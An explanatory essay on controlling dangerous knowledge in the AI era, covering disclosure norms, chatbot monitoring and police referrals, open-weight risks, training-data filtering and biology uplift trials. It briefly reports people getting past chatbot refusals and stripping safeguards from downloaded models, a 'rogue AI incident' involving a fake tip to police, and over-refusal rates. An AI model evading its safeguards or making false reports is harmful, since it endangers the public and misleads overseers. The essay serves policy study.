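Most security researchers prefer to publish software flaws, after giving the maker time to fix them. In *coordinated disclosure*, the finder reports a flaw privately to the software's maker. The maker checks the report and writes a patch, and the two agree on a date to release the patch and announce the flaw. If the maker does nothing, the finder publishes anyway after a deadline. Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days. Without a deadline, a company could leave its customers exposed for years to avoid embarrassment and expense.

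Publishing a flaw helps defenders because it is dangerous whether or not they know about it. Once they know, they can install the patch, watch for attacks that use the flaw, or switch off the vulnerable feature. Other programmers can look for the same mistake in their own code.

The NSA had a reason to keep the Windows flaw secret, since EternalBlue presumably gave it valuable intelligence. Such flaws also tend to stay secret for a long time. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 unpublished flaws in 2017 and estimated that outsiders find only about 6% of such a stockpile in a year. But somebody can also steal the whole stockpile at once. When that happened to the NSA, every user of Windows needed protection within weeks.

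Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Once a flaw is disclosed, defenders therefore have to install the patch before attackers write an attack. They had 59 days between the patch and WannaCry, and may have much less time now that AI models can find and exploit flaws quickly.

Some organizations are attacked before they update because they can't stop work to do it. A hospital may be unable to restart a scanner whenever Microsoft releases a fix, and some devices never receive one. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) notes that the company's update protected newer systems and computers that installed updates automatically. Owners of Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported, got a free patch only when WannaCry was already spreading. A patch also can't stop an employee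 from giving a password to a convincing caller. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by a company that sells security products, found that 79% of ransomware attacks began with abuse of a user's identity, such as a stolen password.

Openness still works better for software than for pathogens, because a company can send a fix to a billion computers in a few days. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days, but American regulators did not authorise it until December 2020, and most people in the world waited even longer for a dose.

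## AI models as a source of dangerous knowledge

Microsoft could repair Windows on a billion computers because it could still send them updates after the sale. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers has even more control, since every question passes through its systems and it can change the model quickly. If the company publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers, anyone can keep a copy and use it where the company can't see. The copy may contain the same facts about viruses or hacking as the company's own version, but its misuse is much harder to notice and stop.

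### Models that a company runs

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run separate programs that scan conversations and block suspicious ones, but the models still answer some of these requests. GAO investigators got past the safeguards of all four chatbots they tested for attack planning. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that 89.6% of its participants, who had little biology experience and a choice of leading models, reported little difficulty getting information that could also help an attacker.

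Refusals also get in the way of honest users. In tests by Reflection, an American start-up, its new model Beam refused or deflected 88.9% of harmful requests but complied with only 81.5% of harmless ones (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Such tests probably include many harmless requests that look suspicious, so most users would see a lower rate of mistaken refusals.

A company can also log what its users ask, which lets it notice misuse that its model failed to refuse. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, found hackers using its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations. It later linked them to the Chinese government. The hackers had got past the model's refusals, but Anthropic could still ban their accounts and warn the victims.

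A banned user can open another account, so bans work much better if the company knows who its customers are. In 2025 OpenAI began asking some developers for a government-issued ID before they could use certain models. Identity checks also make reports to the police more useful, because the company can include the user's name.

Companies can offer different versions of a model to different people. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. The public can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Similarly, sellers of restricted chemicals in Europe ask business customers for proof of their trade. The arrangement is weakest against insiders. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, worked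 at the sort of institution that would presumably qualify.

### The arrest in Sydney

On 18 October 2026, police in Sydney arrested a 29-year-old man who had allegedly told Claude he would go to a local shopping centre and shoot up a childcare centre. Singh (2026) reports in *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans* that Interpol had flagged the conversations. Police charged him with using a communications service to menace, harass or offend.

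Prosecutors said he intended to murder people as the alleged Bondi Beach attacker had done the previous December, when 15 people died, and that releasing him could be catastrophic. His lawyer said the man had been trying to use Claude to treat an ear infection, and that the messages were an outburst caused by stress, with "no weight behind" them. He had no criminal record. The court kept him in custody for a mental health assessment.

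IT之家's *悉尼一男子告诉Claude“自己想枪击托儿所”，被警方逮捕* (2026), a Chinese account based on the Sydney Morning Herald's reporting, says it is unclear whether Anthropic gave Interpol the conversations.

The steps that led to an arrest in Florida three weeks earlier are clearer. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that a woman allegedly told Claude she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and human reviewers read them and told the police. The company's privacy policy lets it share data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm.

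Reports like these let police act early against people whom no punishment would deter. They also alert police to plotters who have told no other person about their plans and have not yet bought anything a shopkeeper might report.

The privacy objection is that people confide in chatbots. The woman in Florida said she used AI like a diary, and the man in Sydney believed his conversations were private, according to his lawyer. Someone frightened by his own violent thoughts may stop telling a chatbot about them if the police might read the conversation, and then nobody can persuade him to get help. An angry sentence is also not the kind of visible preparation that Mill thought officials could act on, though the remark about a new gun comes closer.

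The other main objection is false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has 500 million users and that each year one in 100,000 of them writes something as alarming as the Sydney messages. If 50 of those 5,000 people would really attack, police who visited them all would trouble 99 other people for every attacker they found. Many people would accept that ratio if police only made short visits, but not if they jailed everyone for weeks. A reviewer who sees the whole conversation can probably discard many of the false alarms.

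Some alarms are not caused by a person. iTnews' *Anthropic discloses fake tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* reports that Anthropic attributed the fake tip to an automated test.

A company that worries about false alarms will miss some real attackers. In 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a person who later carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. The company considered telling the police but judged that the messages did not show an imminent threat.

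Monitoring may also become less useful as people learn about it. Plotters learn from every publicised arrest that a company may be reading what they write. Impulsive people will probably keep writing threats, but a careful plotter has a reason to switch to a model that nobody monitors.

### Models that anyone can download

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Once people have downloaded the weights, they can copy and share them indefinitely, as happened with the files for printable guns. If the developer later discovers that the model gives dangerous advice, it can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it.

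The developer of an open-weight model also loses its other controls. The model runs on the user's computer, so the developer receives no logs and can't report anyone. The developer also has no account to ban and doesn't know who has a copy. Users can remove the safeguards built into a downloaded model, and some weaken them by accident while adapting the model for ordinary work. Beam is an open-weight model, so its 88.9% refusal rate applies only to the version that Reflection published.

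A developer can release a model under a licence that forbids misuse, but it has little means of enforcing that licence. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that people in China used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes although the licence prohibited such use.

Some control remains over the largest models because they need expensive computers. One of these models, Beam, has 501.3 billion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they fill about 250 gigabytes of memory, far more than most home computers have. Many users would therefore rent a machine from a company that could check who they are but would not normally know what they asked the model. Users can avoid this check by running smaller models on ordinary laptops, and those models will probably keep getting better.

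A closed model can also become an open one if somebody steals and publishes its weights, just as the NSA's EternalBlue exploit was stolen and published. A company that withholds a model because it is dangerous therefore has to guard it about as carefully as a state guards its secrets.

### How far behind the open models are

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so for a while after a new ability appears, people can get it only from a company that monitors its users. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are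 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

These figures understate the time some defenders have, because companies test their strongest models before release and can give security researchers early access. But a benchmark measures average performance, so an open model could catch up sooner on a particular dangerous skill.

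Open models also affect how developers judge new ones, because a developer can reasonably ask whether its model would add anything to what people can already download. Reflection ran a small trial comparing Beam with Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, and found no material uplift, though the trial covered only planning and no laboratory work. The weakness of such comparisons is that each release can raise the baseline for the next. If ten developers in turn each release a model 10% more helpful to an attacker than the one before, each can call its own contribution small, but the last model is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as helpful as the model they started from.

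### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Nobody can take back a published model, so some developers try to keep dangerous material out of its training data. This is also information control, but it restricts only what the model is trained on, so biologists can still use the papers.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the idea by training language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text without material on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Every model got the same amount of text, 550 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words).

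The filter first searched each document for terms on a list. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed at once. The strict version discarded the rest. A milder version, used in the last stage of training, sent them to a second program that classified them by topic, and it discarded about 5% of the documents in that stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for the whole training.

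O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models a multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for guessing, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models scored about as well as chance in a harder format that kept them from comparing the possible answers. Filtering hardly reduced the models' general knowledge.

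Next, O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after training failed more than ten times sooner. The team admits that 10,000 steps is not much, and that anyone able to do that could probably do more. Good training material may be harder to find, since the research collection they used, along with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make.

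The filtered models also failed when the researchers put a passage with the answer into the prompt, because the models could then use it. A second kind of safeguard helped against this, but no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who already has the passage could read it themselves, so the model would add little. That is true of a single fact, but a model can also explain a difficult paper and help apply it, which may be what a beginner needs most.

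The models in this experiment were also small and fairly weak. A much more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

Moonshot has since tried filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models. Removing material on cyberattacks from its training data cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October 2026 in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filter removed about a sixth of the gain the new model would otherwise have made.

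Filtering training data probably works less well for hacking because so much of hacking is ordinary programming. A model that can find mistakes in code for a programmer to fix can also find them for an attacker. Knowledge of how a particular virus spreads appears in far fewer documents, so a developer can leave it out without making the model much worse at other things. But some biologists need that knowledge for legitimate work, and a filtered model is less useful to them.

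### Testing whether AI helps beginners

Filtering and withholding are justified only if the models would help an attacker. Early evidence that they would was limited. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists past studies, starting with a 2023 classroom exercise that had no comparison group. In 2024 Anthropic ran a controlled trial with 30 experts and found no significant uplift, but the trial used Claude 3, which is now very old. Two laboratory studies in 2025 had only eight and ten participants.

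The largest laboratory trial so far took place in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 77 at random to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks the participants spent four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory. They received only safety training and some general advice on using AI.

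Participants had five tasks, which together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that scientists use to carry genes. Assessors who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

| | Laboratory trial | Computer trial |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
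| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Tasks | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks | Eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest |
| Comparison group | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
| Main result | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Models | Leading models of mid-2025 | Leading models of mid-2025 |

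Four people in the AI group and five in the other completed the core tasks, so AI made no detectable difference to the main result. It did seem to help with parts of the work. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others, though this difference could be due to chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

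Participants found YouTube more helpful than any AI model. Over the weeks, those who had AI came to find it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

So few people succeeded that the trial was too small to show conclusively whether AI helped. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out some difficulties an attacker would face. Participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy materials, or carry out the whole process from beginning to end.

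Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that much of the AI's advice was wrong. Many readers had taken the original result as evidence that tacit knowledge was the obstacle. In the DNA assembly task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group who had asked for the right materials. Only 29 of them used the right materials in the right way, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate was therefore about 41% among people who had a workable plan, compared with 21% among all 56. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

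If they are right, better models will remove part of the obstacle, but probably not all of it, because more than half of those with a workable plan still failed. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, finds that the company's GPT-6 Astra model interprets routine laboratory data better than an earlier model but still falls short in some areas.

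AI already helps a great deal with work at a computer. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets of problems for which the researchers had expert scores. The experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices sometimes ignored or spoiled good advice.

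Novices may also be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask better questions and can recognise a bad answer. There are far more such people than there are experts in making viruses. The review also cites evidence that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from made-to-order DNA.

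The models in both trials are well over a year old. If open-weight models are only three to seven months behind, anyone can already download a better model than the participants used. Nobody has published a laboratory trial of comparable size with the models of late 2026.

### Withholding weights, guarding materials and buying time

People who want companies to withhold the most capable weights argue mainly that publishing them can't be undone, whereas a developer that wrongly keeps a model closed can open it later. An American appeals court reasoned the same way about gun files that their owner had not yet released. The argument is stronger for AI, because one misused model could do far more harm than one gun. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers rather than closing every model, so that a developer opens a model more widely as evidence accumulates that people can manage its risks.

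Withholding model weights has drawbacks. Outside researchers need weights to study how models work, and O'Brien and colleagues released theirs for that reason. Open models also let hospitals and small countries use AI without depending on a few American or Chinese companies. And one developer's restraint achieves little if another publishes an equally capable model, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse. The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so they would remain available even if American developers withheld theirs.

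The opposing view is that motive and material limit attackers more than knowledge does. Few people want to cause mass death, and those who do need money, patience, equipment and, for a virus, DNA from a company that may check the order. Aum Shinrikyo had far more of these than a teenager working alone would, and its attempts at biological weapons still failed. On this view, governments should focus on monitoring purchases and screening DNA orders, which hinder attackers whatever they know. The laboratory trial gives this view some support, since only four of the 77 people given a free laboratory and eight weeks of AI advice succeeded.

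This case is much weaker for hacking, where an attacker needs no rare material and can try again the next day. It also assumes that few people are held back only by lack of skill, and the trials cannot show how many are. They measured *c*, the chance that an attempt is sound, among volunteers in a paid study, so they don't show whether AI also raises *t*, the share of willing people who try.

Others think dangerous abilities will spread whatever anyone does, but that delaying the spread is valuable because it gives defenders time to prepare. Toner, who opposes strict control of access, calls this interval an *adaptation buffer*. Whether it is long enough depends on what defenders need to do. Six months is long enough to find and patch many software flaws, especially if defenders get the best model first. It is short for developing a vaccine, since even in the Covid-19 emergency vaccines took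 almost a year to reach the public. It is far too short for making most new rules. Replacing the American rules on DNA screening took 18 months.

A government that waits for a dangerous model before it starts on defences that take a long time to build will therefore finish after the open version appears. Withholding the weights for an extra year would help only if someone used that year to build them. The belief in material limits is also most useful in practice here, because DNA screening limits access to material and is itself a defence that takes time to build.

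### The law on open release

Few laws stop a developer from publishing a model's weights. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable American framework for open-weight models. China's rules applied to both open and closed models but focused on matters such as content and users' rights. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted weights that were already public. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

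Since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, whether or not their models are open.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must assess and reduce it, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The Act does not forbid them to publish the weights. A voluntary code of practice helps them comply, and Özcan and colleagues note that it stresses safeguards before release because monitoring afterwards is hard.

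A threshold like this can miss efficient models. The usual estimate of training effort is six operations for each active parameter and each token. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters at a time and read 23.8 trillion tokens in its main training, so that stage took

6 × (23.4 × 10⁹) × (23.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about a third of the European threshold. Later stages added more, so Beam may or may not exceed it. The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk for other reasons, but only if it notices the model.

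### Knowledge of how to train a model

A government that wanted to stop others from training dangerous models would find much of the knowledge already public. The report on Beam describes at length how Reflection chose its data, trained the model and recovered from breakdowns. Engineers also carry what they know from one company to the next, and inspectors cannot count algorithms or find them by searching at a border.

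Chips are easier to control, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones and a large data centre is hard to hide. Reflection used 6,144 chips for about 22 days in Beam's main training, then about 10,500 for four weeks in a later stage. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Some researchers want governments to go further by tracking where these chips are or limiting how many a developer may use for one model.

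Limits on computing power work only if training a dangerous model always takes a great deal of it. A nuclear bomb needs a minimum amount of material to sustain a chain reaction, but no comparable minimum is known for AI. Researchers from Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued for four years, the requirement would halve six times, and training a model like Beam would take 96 chips instead of 6,144. A university department or a modest company could afford them. The closer nuclear parallel is the centrifuge, which made it possible to enrich uranium in a smaller plant that was easier to hide.

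The limits also depend on governments imposing them before the dangerous model exists. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a cap on training would not affect anyone who already had the weights. Nearly every country with many chips would also have to take part. Export rules did not stop A. Q. Khan's network, and smugglers have already moved restricted chips through third countries.

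Limits on chips can still delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, as secrecy about uranium enrichment did. They work best on the newest and largest models, which nobody has yet had time to prepare for.

Some writers would back such limits with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect great powers to deter one another from racing for control through AI, because each could sabotage a rival's project, starting with hacking and escalating to bombing its data centres. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*. Such threats might work on a government, which has data centres that satellites can see and much else to lose. They could also go wrong, because it is harder to judge how close a rival's AI project is to success than to count the rival's missiles.

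Threats of retaliation between states would not directly deter a small group. A few people with a downloaded model and a rented server have nothing that a foreign air force could find, so Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on keeping chips and weights away from them. One state could threaten another for sheltering the group, but Russia has sheltered ransomware gangs for years with few consequences, and a government can't hand over people it hasn't found. The threats could have more effect on developers, because only a few companies can train the most capable models and their governments know where to find them. If the United States and China each believed that the other's open models endangered both countries, they could agree to stop the riskiest releases. Each could check fairly easily whether the other had kept the agreement, because any released weights would be on the internet. It would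 be too late to withdraw a model once it was released, but the threat of retaliation might still prevent the next release.
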